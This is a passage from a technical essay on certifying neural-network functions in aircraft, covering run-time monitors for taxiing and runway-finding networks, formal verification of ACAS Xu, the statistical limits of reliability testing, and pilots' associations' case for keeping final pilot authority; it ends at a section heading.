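In return, manufacturers can use a component whose development records would never satisfy DO-178C, or one whose source code its supplier won't release. One aim of the standard for this approach is to let them improve the complex function after certification with little change to the approval. Under learning assurance, by contrast, each retrained version of the runway finder needs new evidence.

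### How early the monitor must act

A monitor that acts when the aircraft reaches a safety limit acts too late, because the aircraft keeps moving while the system responds. Engineers therefore set the switching threshold some way inside the limit. For an aircraft drifting sideways on a taxiway, the threshold is

*y* = *L* − *e* − *ud* − *s*,

where *L* is the greatest safe distance from the centreline, *e* is the monitor's own position error, *u* is the sideways speed, *d* is the delay before the brakes act, and *s* is how far the aircraft moves sideways while stopping.

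Suppose the limit is 8 m, the monitor's error is 1 m and the delay is one second. An aircraft taxiing at 10 m/s and pointing 5° away from the centreline moves 0.9 m sideways during the delay. If it then brakes at 2 m/s², it stops in 25 m and moves another 2.2 m sideways. The threshold is therefore 8 − 1 − 0.9 − 2.2 = 3.9 m. At half the speed, it is about 6 m. At the original speed but pointing 10° away, it is only 0.9 m, so the monitor would have to brake almost as soon as the aircraft left the centreline.

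The monitor should therefore keep calculating where the aircraft would end up if it braked now, rather than use a fixed line on the pavement as the threshold. Engineers also have to decide when the network may take control again. If it gets control back as soon as the aircraft crosses to the safe side of the threshold, the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers.

Detecting a failure early helps only if the aircraft can still reach a safe state. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) defines a recovery set as a set of states in which a simple rule can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely, using only the sensors that still work. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a set, but one flying above trees is not, and ordering it to land may make things worse. The paper's controller steers normally but adjusts the route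 as little as possible to ensure that the vehicle can always reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. For a taxiing aircraft, stopping is usually enough. An aeroplane on approach cannot stop, so recovery is harder, as a later section discusses.

### The taxiing experiments

Boeing's experimental network TaxiNet has been the main test case for these ideas. It uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the centreline in degrees. A conventional controller then uses the two numbers to steer. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline.

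Networks of this kind have steered aircraft off the runway in simulation. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a runway marking that led TaxiNet to do so. Sinha and colleagues trained a taxiing network on images from clear mornings and ran it 20 times. Rain began 20 seconds into each run, the network's estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway all 20 times.

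Collins Aerospace and three research partners built a run-time assurance system around a network on Boeing's taxiing platform. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for part of the work through its Assured Autonomy programme. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the distance from the centreline without using the network:

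- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity, as measured by satellite navigation, to work out how far it has moved sideways. The system prefers this estimate.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the painted centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations and serves as a last resort.

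A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, but the designers used it only to let the aircraft resume after an intervention. A separate program picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and another then orders the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt, depending on where it is and where it would stop. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. Collins generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

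To provoke failures, the team trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. Cofer shows the morning-only network with and without the monitors. With them, the system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. He does not report the number of runs or the rate of missed or needless interventions, so the demonstration shows that the architecture can work but not how often it would fail.

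Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, tried to calculate such a rate for TaxiNet. They tested the network on 11,108 images and tabulated how likely each kind of misreading was. A program called a model checker then worked through the possible sequences of readings and movements to find the probability that the aircraft would stray more than 8 m from the centreline or turn more than 35°. The network was not accurate enough to use alone, since it put the aircraft's heading in the correct one of three bands on only 70% of the images.

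They repeated the analysis with a guard made of rules extracted from the network itself. If an image fails the guard's check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive failures. The guard accepted 9,125 images, or 82.1%. They treat each check as independent, so the chance of three failures in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. Real frames taken a fraction of a second apart show nearly the same pavement in the same light, so one failure makes the next much more likely, and the true figure could be far higher. They also assume that conditions in service match those in the test images, which excludes events like the rain in Sinha and colleagues' simulations, when a guard is most needed.

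Researchers have also applied run-time assurance to tasks other than taxiing. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance system in which a neural network and a conventional planner each propose a route around another aircraft. Trusted software predicts where both routes lead and selects one. The tests included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. NASA has flown small drones with safety software that ran independently of an unassured autopilot and could respond to a hazard automatically or through the pilot (Ancel, 2024).

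The collision-avoidance monitor has a much easier task than one for a runway finder, because the other aircraft broadcasts its position and a runway does not. The monitor can therefore compare the planned routes with a set of coordinates.

### One missed error in 10,000

Suppose the runway finder gives seriously wrong guidance once in 1,000 approaches. If unannounced wrong guidance would be hazardous, it must happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. If one approach counts as one flight hour, the share of errors that go unannounced, *m*, can be at most 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴, so the monitor may miss at most one error in 10,000. The best argument for run-time assurance is that it allows a mediocre network to take part in a function with such a strict limit on dangerous failures.

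The recovery function's failures count toward the same allowance, because a failure after a correct warning may be just as bad as no warning. If engineers divide the allowance equally, the monitor and the recovery function can each fail at most once in 20,000 network errors.

Even a perfect monitor can't make the network right more often. The guidance would still disappear once in 1,000 approaches, which is about the limit for a minor failure condition. On an approach in low cloud, where losing the guidance might be a major failure condition, the network itself would have to fail 100 times less often.

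The multiplication also fails if the monitor and the network go wrong on the same inputs. Suppose the monitor misses one in 10,000 of most kinds of network error, but 1% of the errors happen when low sun reflects off a wet runway and dazzles both. If the monitor misses half of those, then

*m* = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0051.

The system would then give wrong guidance without a warning in about one of every 200,000 approaches, which is about 50 times too often. Nearly all of these failures would come from the 1% of errors with a shared cause, so making the monitor better at catching the other 99% would hardly help.

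Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they can't easily rule it out by testing. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than one error in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 network errors without a single miss. At one error per 1,000 approaches, that would take about 30 million approaches. They can produce errors faster in a simulator, but only the kinds it can reproduce. The case for a low miss rate *m* therefore rests mostly on an argument that the monitor and the network are independent.

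*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations meant to inform the FAA, requires the monitor and the backup to keep working under conditions that cause the complex function to fail.

### Finding an independent check

Satellite navigation provides a good example of a check. A receiver needs signals from four satellites to work out its position and the time. With a fifth, it can test whether all the measurements agree and warn the pilot if they don't. Brat and Pai cite this as a form of run-time assurance already in use. A picture of a runway has no extra measurements to compare, and the obvious way to check the AI's interpretation is to interpret the picture again.

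*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) describes a second network that examines TaxiNet's camera image and predicts whether it will lead to failure. This detector learned, for example, that an image that led to failure by day was harmless at night, because the runway lights helped TaxiNet find the aircraft's position. But such a detector has the same certification problem as the network it monitors, and dirt on the camera window could affect both.

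The Collins monitors use conventional algorithms, which avoids the first difficulty but only part of the second. The GPS monitor accumulates small errors as it adds up velocities, so the system corrects it with the computer-vision estimate. The inertial monitor gets its starting position from one of the other two. A knock that moved the camera slightly out of line could shift the network's estimate, then the vision monitor's and, after the next correction, the GPS monitor's, so they might all give the same wrong answer.

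Cofer himself asks whether anyone can really build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. The runway finder raises a further difficulty. If a simple, trusted system can locate the runway, it is unclear why the aircraft shouldn't use that system to land.

Proponents can reply that a check needn't be as accurate as the guidance, and that different sensors can catch different errors without relying on the camera or its window. If the finder mistakes a taxiway 150 m away for the runway, a satellite position accurate to 50 m, combined with a surveyed map, is enough to expose the error. If it places the runway 300 m too close on a three-degree descent, its reported height above the runway will be about 16 m too low. Over level terrain, a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, would reveal the discrepancy.

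These cross-checks are good at catching gross errors, which are the most likely to kill people, but less good at catching smaller ones. The edge of a 45 m wide runway is 22.5 m from its centreline, so a check with a tolerance of 50 m would pass guidance that led onto the grass. A satellite system accurate enough to catch that error could probably guide the approach itself.

The network might still be useful when the satellite signal fails, but the monitor would then have to rely on something else. Inertial sensors can fill in for a short time. If their position estimate drifts at one nautical mile per hour, it will be off by about 31 m after a minute, so a check with a 15 m tolerance would be reliable for less than 30 seconds. That might be long enough for the last part of an approach, but not for a whole one.

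### Switching when nothing is wrong

Monitors also intervene when they shouldn't. If the runway finder's monitor raised a false alarm on 1% of approaches, it would withdraw good guidance ten times in 1,000 approaches and bad guidance once, so ten of its eleven interventions would be needless. Each false alarm would force the crew to go around or change plans late. A taxiing aircraft that halts needlessly may block a runway on which another is about to land.

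Part of the problem is choosing what the monitor should detect. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), some of TaxiNet's large position errors did not endanger the aircraft. A monitor that reacts to every large error will sometimes stop the aircraft unnecessarily. It is better to check whether the aircraft is heading for a limit, as the Collins system does, although this leaves less time to act.

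Brat and Pai accept that a more critical function may justify more false warnings. The runway finder has little room for them, because correct warnings alone use up the one-in-1,000 allowance for a minor condition.

### How much credit authorities give

Developers would benefit most from being allowed to build the network to a lower assurance level than the whole function requires. Conventional aircraft practice already allows something similar when independent parts protect against the same failure. If wrong guidance from a runway finder is hazardous, the monitor might then be built to level B and the network to level C, which would bring the network within the cap in the draft ARP6983/ED-324 standard.

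ASTM presents run-time assurance as either an alternative or a complement to design-time assurance. Brat and Pai accept it only as a complement. They hold that a monitor doesn't relieve the developer of any duty to assure the complex function, because the parts may interact in hazardous ways and good development is a second line of defence. They also point out that ASTM warns designers in its standard not to use run-time assurance to make up for poor design.

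EASA is also cautious, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it does not allow a reduction in level simply because a learned component is part of a larger system. That leaves open whether an applicant could earn a reduction by proving that a monitor is independent. Bezzecchi and colleagues also list run-time monitors among the methods being considered as acceptable means of compliance. EASA's Concept Paper includes a use case on an automatic taxiing system, which EASA worked through with Boeing.

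The architecture has advanced further where an accident would do less harm. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it can't reach a populated one. They also describe an FAA specialist's design for a small aeroplane's autopilot that keeps learning in flight. A conventional recovery function corrects the autopilot, and the pilot can disconnect the autopilot if the recovery function fails. The design is a worked example in a standard, not an approved product.

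American research completed since then has not settled the matter. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* assessed run-time assurance among other methods and still recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI. Cofer includes run-time assurance in a 2023 list of useful tools, but considers visual landing one of the most complex and critical applications and does not yet expect complex networks to meet the highest assurance objectives.

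A monitor that uses separate sensors to check for gross errors would make the runway finder much safer, and there seems to be little reason to build a runway finder without one. But the claim that the monitor misses only one error in 10,000 depends on how often the network errs and in what conditions, which the developer can learn only by studying the network.

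## The case for demonstrating the trained model's behaviour by proof or by statistics

If a network's weights are frozen, engineers can study the exact network being approved before the aircraft flies. Some researchers therefore want most of the evidence to come from the trained network. They would either prove that it behaves correctly for every input in a stated range, or run it long enough to establish a statistical upper bound on its failure rate.

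Supporters of proof or statistical testing argue that a careful process can still produce a bad network, and the history of ACAS Xu supports them. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the position and speed of a nearby aircraft and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated a score for each advisory in millions of possible situations and stored the scores in a table. The table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and more than 2 GB even after they thinned it out. To get it under 120 MB so that it would run on existing avionics, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the scores in about a thousandth of the space (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2018).

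The training data was unusually good because the table supplied the scores at all 120 million of its points, so nobody had to label anything by hand. Yet in ten million simulated encounters, the aircraft came dangerously close about 25% more often with the first networks than with the table, even though plots of those networks' advisories looked much like the table's.

One cause was an abrupt jump in the table's scores, which small networks reproduce badly. The team took the jump out of the training data and put it back afterwards with an ordinary calculation. After that and one more change to the training, the network had 1.451 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.472 with the table, a difference small enough to be chance. A reviewer who saw only the development records of the first version would have had little reason to reject it.

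### What a verifier does

Julian and colleagues acknowledge that millions of simulated encounters cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible situation. A program called a verifier can sometimes provide that guarantee because of how these networks calculate.

Each unit in an ACAS Xu network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. This is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Every unit is therefore either on or off, and once the state of every unit is known, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. The network is piecewise linear, meaning that a different linear formula applies in each part of its input range.

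Engineers give the verifier a property of the form "for every input in this region, the output stays in that set". The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that produces an output outside the set. If it finds one, the property is false and the engineers know which input breaks it. If it can show that no counterexample exists, the property holds for every input in the region, including those that nobody tested.

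Take a network with one input, *x*, and two units, whose output is

max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

The property is that the output is at most 2 for every *x* between −1 and 2. When *x* is positive, only the first unit is on and the output is *x*, so a counterexample would need *x* to be greater than 2. When *x* is negative, only the second unit is on and the output is −*x*, so a counterexample would need *x* to be less than −2. Both are outside the region, so checking these two cases with algebra proves the property for infinitely many inputs.

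Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The paper's verifier, also called Reluplex, avoids examining most of the combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities, by letting a unit's output temporarily disagree with the ReLU rule and then repairing it. It considers "on" and "off" as separate cases only after repairing the same unit several times. It also calculates limits on each unit's total. If the total can't be negative anywhere in the region, the unit must be on. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units into cases, these limits often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

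### The ten properties

The table shows what the team checked in 2017. A lower score means a better advisory.

| | Situation | Required behaviour | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held for 41; 4 ran out of time |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1; failed for 35 |
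| 3 | Intruder directly ahead, approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all |
| 5 | Nearby intruder approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Held |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
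| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Failed |
| 9 | Nearby intruder, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Held |
| 10 | Distant intruder, different network and region from property 6 | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |

Of the 171 checks, 130 succeeded, 36 found a counterexample and five did not finish. Some were slow, and the check of property 6 took 50 hours for a single network.

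The failure of property 8 was a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, which confirmed a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For the 35 failures of property 2, the developers concluded that the requirement was wrong. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the developers decided that this was acceptable. Verification often exposes mistakes in requirements, which is useful, but a proof shows only that a network satisfies the property as written, and that property may be wrong.

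Property 3 illustrates this better than the failures do. It covers head-on encounters only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn changes the heading by only three degrees in that time. Although the property sounds like a guarantee against head-on collisions, the proof only rules out an absurd advisory at a point when no advisory would help much.

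Katz and colleagues also checked how far they could disturb an input before the advisory changed. For one of the five arbitrary inputs they tested on one network, Reluplex proved that no disturbance of up to 0.025 in any of the network's input values could change the advisory, but it found a disturbance of no more than 0.05 that changed it. They could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only on small networks.

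### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part and that there were 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the field has come since Reluplex. The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 ACAS Xu networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Three verifiers solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

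The best verifiers use graphics processors to calculate limits on what the network can output across a region of inputs. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifiers divide the problem into smaller cases and try again.

They can also work on much larger networks, provided the question is narrow. In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether small changes to the pixels can alter the answer of an image classifier with 138 million weights. For another set, Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, with properties such as "if these sensor readings lie in this range, the estimate must lie in that one". These properties are close to what an engineer would write in a requirements document.

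Proofs remain difficult even for tiny images. Developers trained one network, which sorts 32-by-32-pixel photographs into ten classes, specifically to make such proofs easier. The organisers report that it classifies 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly. For only 66% of the images could they prove that the network was right and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. The strongest verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on another 6.6%.

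Verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers tested on the main set of problems returned at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner returned one such result, and the worst returned 955. Rounding is part of the difficulty. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so an answer very close to the boundary can change with the software that runs the network. Katz and colleagues had already warned that Reluplex's arithmetic did not guarantee a sound proof. An authority would therefore also have to ask for evidence about the verifier, or for a proof that a simpler program can check. The competition's organisers want to require such proofs eventually. Engineers also need to verify the rounded version of the network that runs on the aircraft's processor.

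### From one advisory to a whole encounter

The ten properties concern single advisories, and Katz and colleagues left it to later work to prove that following the advisories prevents collisions. That proof has to cover the closed loop, in which the network's output moves the aircraft and its new position becomes the network's next input.

One method starts with a set of possible positions, works out every advisory the network could issue from them, and calculates where the aircraft could be one second later. It then repeats this from the new, larger set. To keep the calculation manageable, the verifier has to round each set outwards. After enough steps, the set may include collisions that could never happen, in which case the result is inconclusive.

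Another method is to look for a set of safe states that the aircraft can't leave. If a verifier proves that every state in the set leads to another state in the set one step later, the aircraft stays safe for as long as the network is in control. The 2026 competition included problems of this kind for control tasks with two to six state variables, and three verifiers solved all of them. It also included a stability problem for a simplified quadcopter, in which a second neural network approximated the physics. A proof for that problem applies to the real quadcopter only as far as the second network matches its motion.

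Closed-loop proof gets much closer to what an authority cares about, but it is practical only where engineers can describe the whole situation in a few numbers.

### No formula for a runway

For ACAS Xu, "an intruder directly ahead" is a range of distances and angles. The equivalent for the runway finder would be the set of every possible camera image that contains a runway 1 km away, and nobody can define that set in pixel values, just as nobody could write the finder's detailed requirements.

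Researchers have settled for regions they can define. They usually take an image that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to its pixels don't alter the model's answer. The proof doesn't cover larger but ordinary differences, such as a cloud shadow that darkens half the runway by 60 brightness levels. The region also includes countless patterns of faint speckle that no camera would produce, and a verifier may fail to prove the property because of one of them.

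Testing a model against camera movement is more realistic than testing it against random pixel changes, but verifying its behaviour is harder. Ladner and colleagues describe problems in which the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. By comparison, an aeroplane approaching at 70 m/s travels 3.5 m between frames at 20 frames a second.

A more promising approach uses a second neural network to generate images. In one of the competition's problems, researchers joined such a generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The generator takes only four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers that control variations in the scene. The verifier can then consider every combination of these four numbers instead of working with pixel values. But the resulting proof covers only the scenes that the generator can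 draw. If the generator never learned to draw fresh tar lines, for example, the proof doesn't cover how the steering network responds to them. Engineers still have to show that the generated images cover the real ones, which they can't prove formally.

Proof therefore suits small networks whose inputs are measured quantities. Embraer's overrun-alerting system looks like a good candidate. A verifier can confirm that the runway finder resists sensor noise and small disturbances, but engineers have to run the finder to measure how well it recognises runways.

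### Three billion hours

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *p* per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is e^(−*pn*). If the test is long enough to make this 5%, a system with a failure rate of *p* or worse would have had at most one chance in 20 of passing. Engineers who see no failures can then claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*. The length of the test comes from

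e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

The table applies this to the target for each grade of failure condition. The last column assumes 100 test aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year.

| Failure condition | Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 11 days |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 years |
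| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 30,000 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the requirement from about 3 ÷ *p* to 4.7 ÷ *p*.

If a company reports that its system has flown for 1,200 hours without a failure, that expensive test programme supports a claim no better than 3 ÷ 1,200, or 2.5 failures per 1,000 hours. This misses even the target for a minor failure condition. A system that failed once in 1,000 hours on average would have a 30% chance of completing the same programme without a failure.

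Even that is generous for the runway finder, which does nothing useful during the cruise. If each flight lasts two hours, 1,200 hours include only 600 approaches, and the company can claim only that the finder fails on fewer than one approach in 200. The approaches must also be independent and representative, so 600 approaches to the same airport in sunny weather would count as fewer.

### The infeasibility argument

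*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993, turned this arithmetic into a general argument about ordinary software. Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, assumed a target of one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. The paper then considers ways people had hoped to shorten the test.

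One hope was to find and fix faults, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first few faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The later faults take longest to find because they hardly ever cause a failure.

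Butler and Finelli also considered running the tests faster than real time. They found that this works for a system that receives an input once a month, but not for flight controls that receive ten or more a second. Faster computers have since made it more practical. At 20 frames a second, 3 billion hours of approaches would contain about 2 × 10¹⁴ frames, which a thousand processors, each handling 1,000 frames a second, could process in about seven years. The obstacle now is obtaining that many realistic images, each with a correct answer to compare against.

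The last option was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine their outputs by voting. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will hardly ever fail together. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures, and engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an earlier experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks trained on the same images are unlikely to fail more independently than those programs did.

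They concluded that authorities must either accept failure rates that tests can confirm or give up confirming failure rates by experiment. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

Authorities already accept development assurance for an autopilot in place of a 3-billion-hour test. A neural network lacks the traceability that makes this substitute credible, so it is not inconsistent to demand the test for a network.

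Testing can still establish less demanding claims. If a monitor with separate sensors catches most of the finder's errors, the network might need to avoid serious errors on only 999 approaches in 1,000. Engineers could show this with 3,000 error-free approaches, or with a longer test that included a few errors. An airline fleet could also fly 300,000 hours, which is enough for a major failure condition.

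### Getting more from each hour

Simulation is the obvious way to get more approaches. It has a good record in collision avoidance, because a few positions and speeds describe an encounter between two aircraft and engineers have a good understanding of how aircraft move. A simulator for the runway finder must also draw what the camera would see, and it can't reveal a failure caused by something it never draws. Suppose one real approach in 100,000 includes such a thing, and the finder fails on half of those. It then fails on one real approach in 200,000 for this reason, even if it completes millions of simulated approaches.

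Engineers can test the simulator by recreating real approaches and checking that the network makes the same errors on the simulated images as on the real ones. An authority should ask for this test. But if engineers recreate 3,000 real approaches and find no discrepancy, they can claim with 95% confidence only that discrepancies affect fewer than one approach in 1,000. The number of real approaches therefore limits how far the simulator can be trusted on rare events.

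Importance sampling makes better use of a limited number of test approaches. Engineers deliberately test rare, difficult conditions far more often than they occur, then correct for this in the calculation. In the earlier example, the finder gives bad guidance on 2% of approaches to a wet runway in low sun, and one approach in 200 meets those conditions. Ten thousand representative approaches would include about 50 in those conditions, with about one error among them. If engineers ran all 10,000 in low sun on wet runways, they would see about 200 errors and could estimate the error rate in those conditions to within about 14%. They would then divide that rate by 200 to find how much those conditions add to the overall error rate.

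The saving is large, but the estimate depends on the assumed frequency of "one in 200". If low sun on a wet runway is really ten times as common, the estimate of its contribution is ten times too low. Engineers must also know which conditions to emphasise, so the method is much better at measuring known weaknesses than at finding new ones.

Statisticians have another way to reduce the hours, which is to give credit for evidence that existed before the test. In a conservative Bayesian analysis, an assessor might start with 90% confidence that the system contains no dangerous fault at all. For the other 10%, the assessor assumes whatever failure rate would make the final result worst. A high rate would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a very low one would do little harm, so the worst case is a rate of about 1 ÷ *n*. After *n* failure-free hours, the average expected failure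 rate is then at most about

(0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (1 ÷ *n*) × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.04 ÷ *n*.

For one in a billion, that means about 40 million hours. This is substantially fewer than the earlier 3 billion, though the comparison is loose because the new figure limits an average and the earlier one was a 95% limit.

The argument depends on whether the 90% is justified. It might be for a small network that a verifier has checked over its entire input range, but it would be very hard to defend for a network that interprets camera images and is known to misread some of them. Combining proof and statistics therefore works best for the networks that are already the easiest to certify.

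The remaining option is to collect the hours in service. An airline could run the runway finder in the background, with its guidance hidden from the crew, and compare its output with a radio landing aid. If 500 aircraft each made four approaches a day, they would make 730,000 a year. A year without a serious error would support a serious-error rate of about four per million approaches. The developer could then release the finder for clear daylight first and extend its use as the record grew.

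Staged release seems the most convincing of these replies because it uses real images. But the radio aids that provide the comparison are at well-equipped airports, and the finder would be most valuable at airports without them. A million approaches in clear daylight would also provide little evidence about performance in haze. At this pace, meeting the hazardous target would take about 41 years.

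Conditions may change while the record accumulates, for example if airports install a new type of runway light. Engineers call this drift, and can look for it by comparing images and outputs from service with those from development. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a conference paper from the University of the Witwatersrand, found that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or depends on processes run by developers and operators.

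### What an update does to the record

A statistical claim based on flight hours applies only to the version of the model that was flown. When programmers change one branch of a conventional program, they can often show which other parts it affects and retest those, but retraining a network may change all its weights.

When Julian and colleagues removed some of the smallest weights from an ACAS Xu network, its advisories changed in scattered places across the whole range of situations. Their retraining reduced near collisions by about 21% between the first and final versions, but the share of encounters that triggered an alert rose from 57% to 65%, and the system became more likely to end an alert and then start another. The new networks were better overall, but it would not have been safe to assume that the old results still applied.

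Strictly, then, the count returns to zero with every new version, which discourages developers from retraining a model to fix a fault. Suppose the finder has flown 300,000 hours when an airline discovers that it has trouble with fresh tar lines. A retrained version should be safer, but the developer would lose a record that took years to build.

Engineers can recover some of the evidence if the aircraft stored their images. They can replay every past approach through the new network and examine each one where its output differs from the old network's. They must keep some of those approaches out of the retraining, or the replay will only confirm that the network has memorised them. Replay also can't show what would have happened if different guidance had changed the aeroplane's position.

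Proofs are easier to renew, because a verifier can recheck all 186 ACAS Xu problems on retrained networks in six hours at most. The format the competition introduced in 2026 also lets engineers write properties about more than one network, so they could check whether a new version ever differs from the old one by more than a stated amount, at least for inputs they can describe in numbers. For the camera network, the developer could run the new version in the background on aircraft that still use the old one, so that it builds up its own record before any crew relies on it.

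## The case for keeping a pilot with final authority

Engineers who write an operational design domain, a monitor's rules or a test plan have to decide in advance what could go wrong. Pilots' associations argue that no one will foresee every situation, so an airliner needs trained people on board with final authority over what it does.

Three organisations make most of this case. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) represents more than 78,000 pilots in the United States and Canada, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) represents pilots in Europe, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) represents pilots' associations worldwide. ALPA prioritises keeping at least two pilots on the flight deck. Its president, Ambrosi (2024), calls it a misconception that airliners largely fly themselves.

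The European Cockpit Association (ECA) calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport in *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*. It argues that automated systems often fail in novel or ambiguous situations, where a pilot can work out what is happening, put safety ahead of cost and overrule the automation. International rules already give the pilot in command final authority over the flight, and European rules let that pilot depart from procedures in an emergency. The ECA cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a warning about automation that sidelines pilots' judgement and leaves them without the information they need.

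The associations also cite cross-checking, in which each pilot watches for the other's mistakes. IFALPA told the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization that automation can make two pilots safer but can't make up for a missing one.

For AI in particular, ECA and IFALPA, in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, set these conditions:

- The AI offers the pilot options, never a single fixed outcome, and shows how it selected them and how confident it is.
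- The pilot chooses an option, or none, and starts any action.
- The pilot can override any automation that acts on the AI's output.
- The AI meets the same certification standard as any other system. A "black box", whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or trace, is unsuitable for use on board.

These conditions are based on the principle that pilots should have as much control over a decision as they have responsibility for its result.

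The runway finder would have trouble meeting these conditions. A pilot can choose between three diversion airports that an AI suggests, but can't approve every steering correction from a system that processes 20 frames a second. The nearest equivalent is to let the pilot decide whether to use the finder for an approach, and disconnect it if it goes wrong.

The condition on black boxes is harder to meet. Read strictly, it would bar any camera-based network from guiding an airliner, however accurate it was and however easily the pilot could overrule it, because nobody can trace how the network's weights detect a runway in an image. On a looser reading, it might be enough to record the network's images, outputs and confidence, because the associations also want investigators to be able to reconstruct what the crew saw.

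Final authority is also less useful in cloud, because the pilot has nothing to compare the guidance with and so may see no reason to overrule the finder.

### What the second pilot contributes

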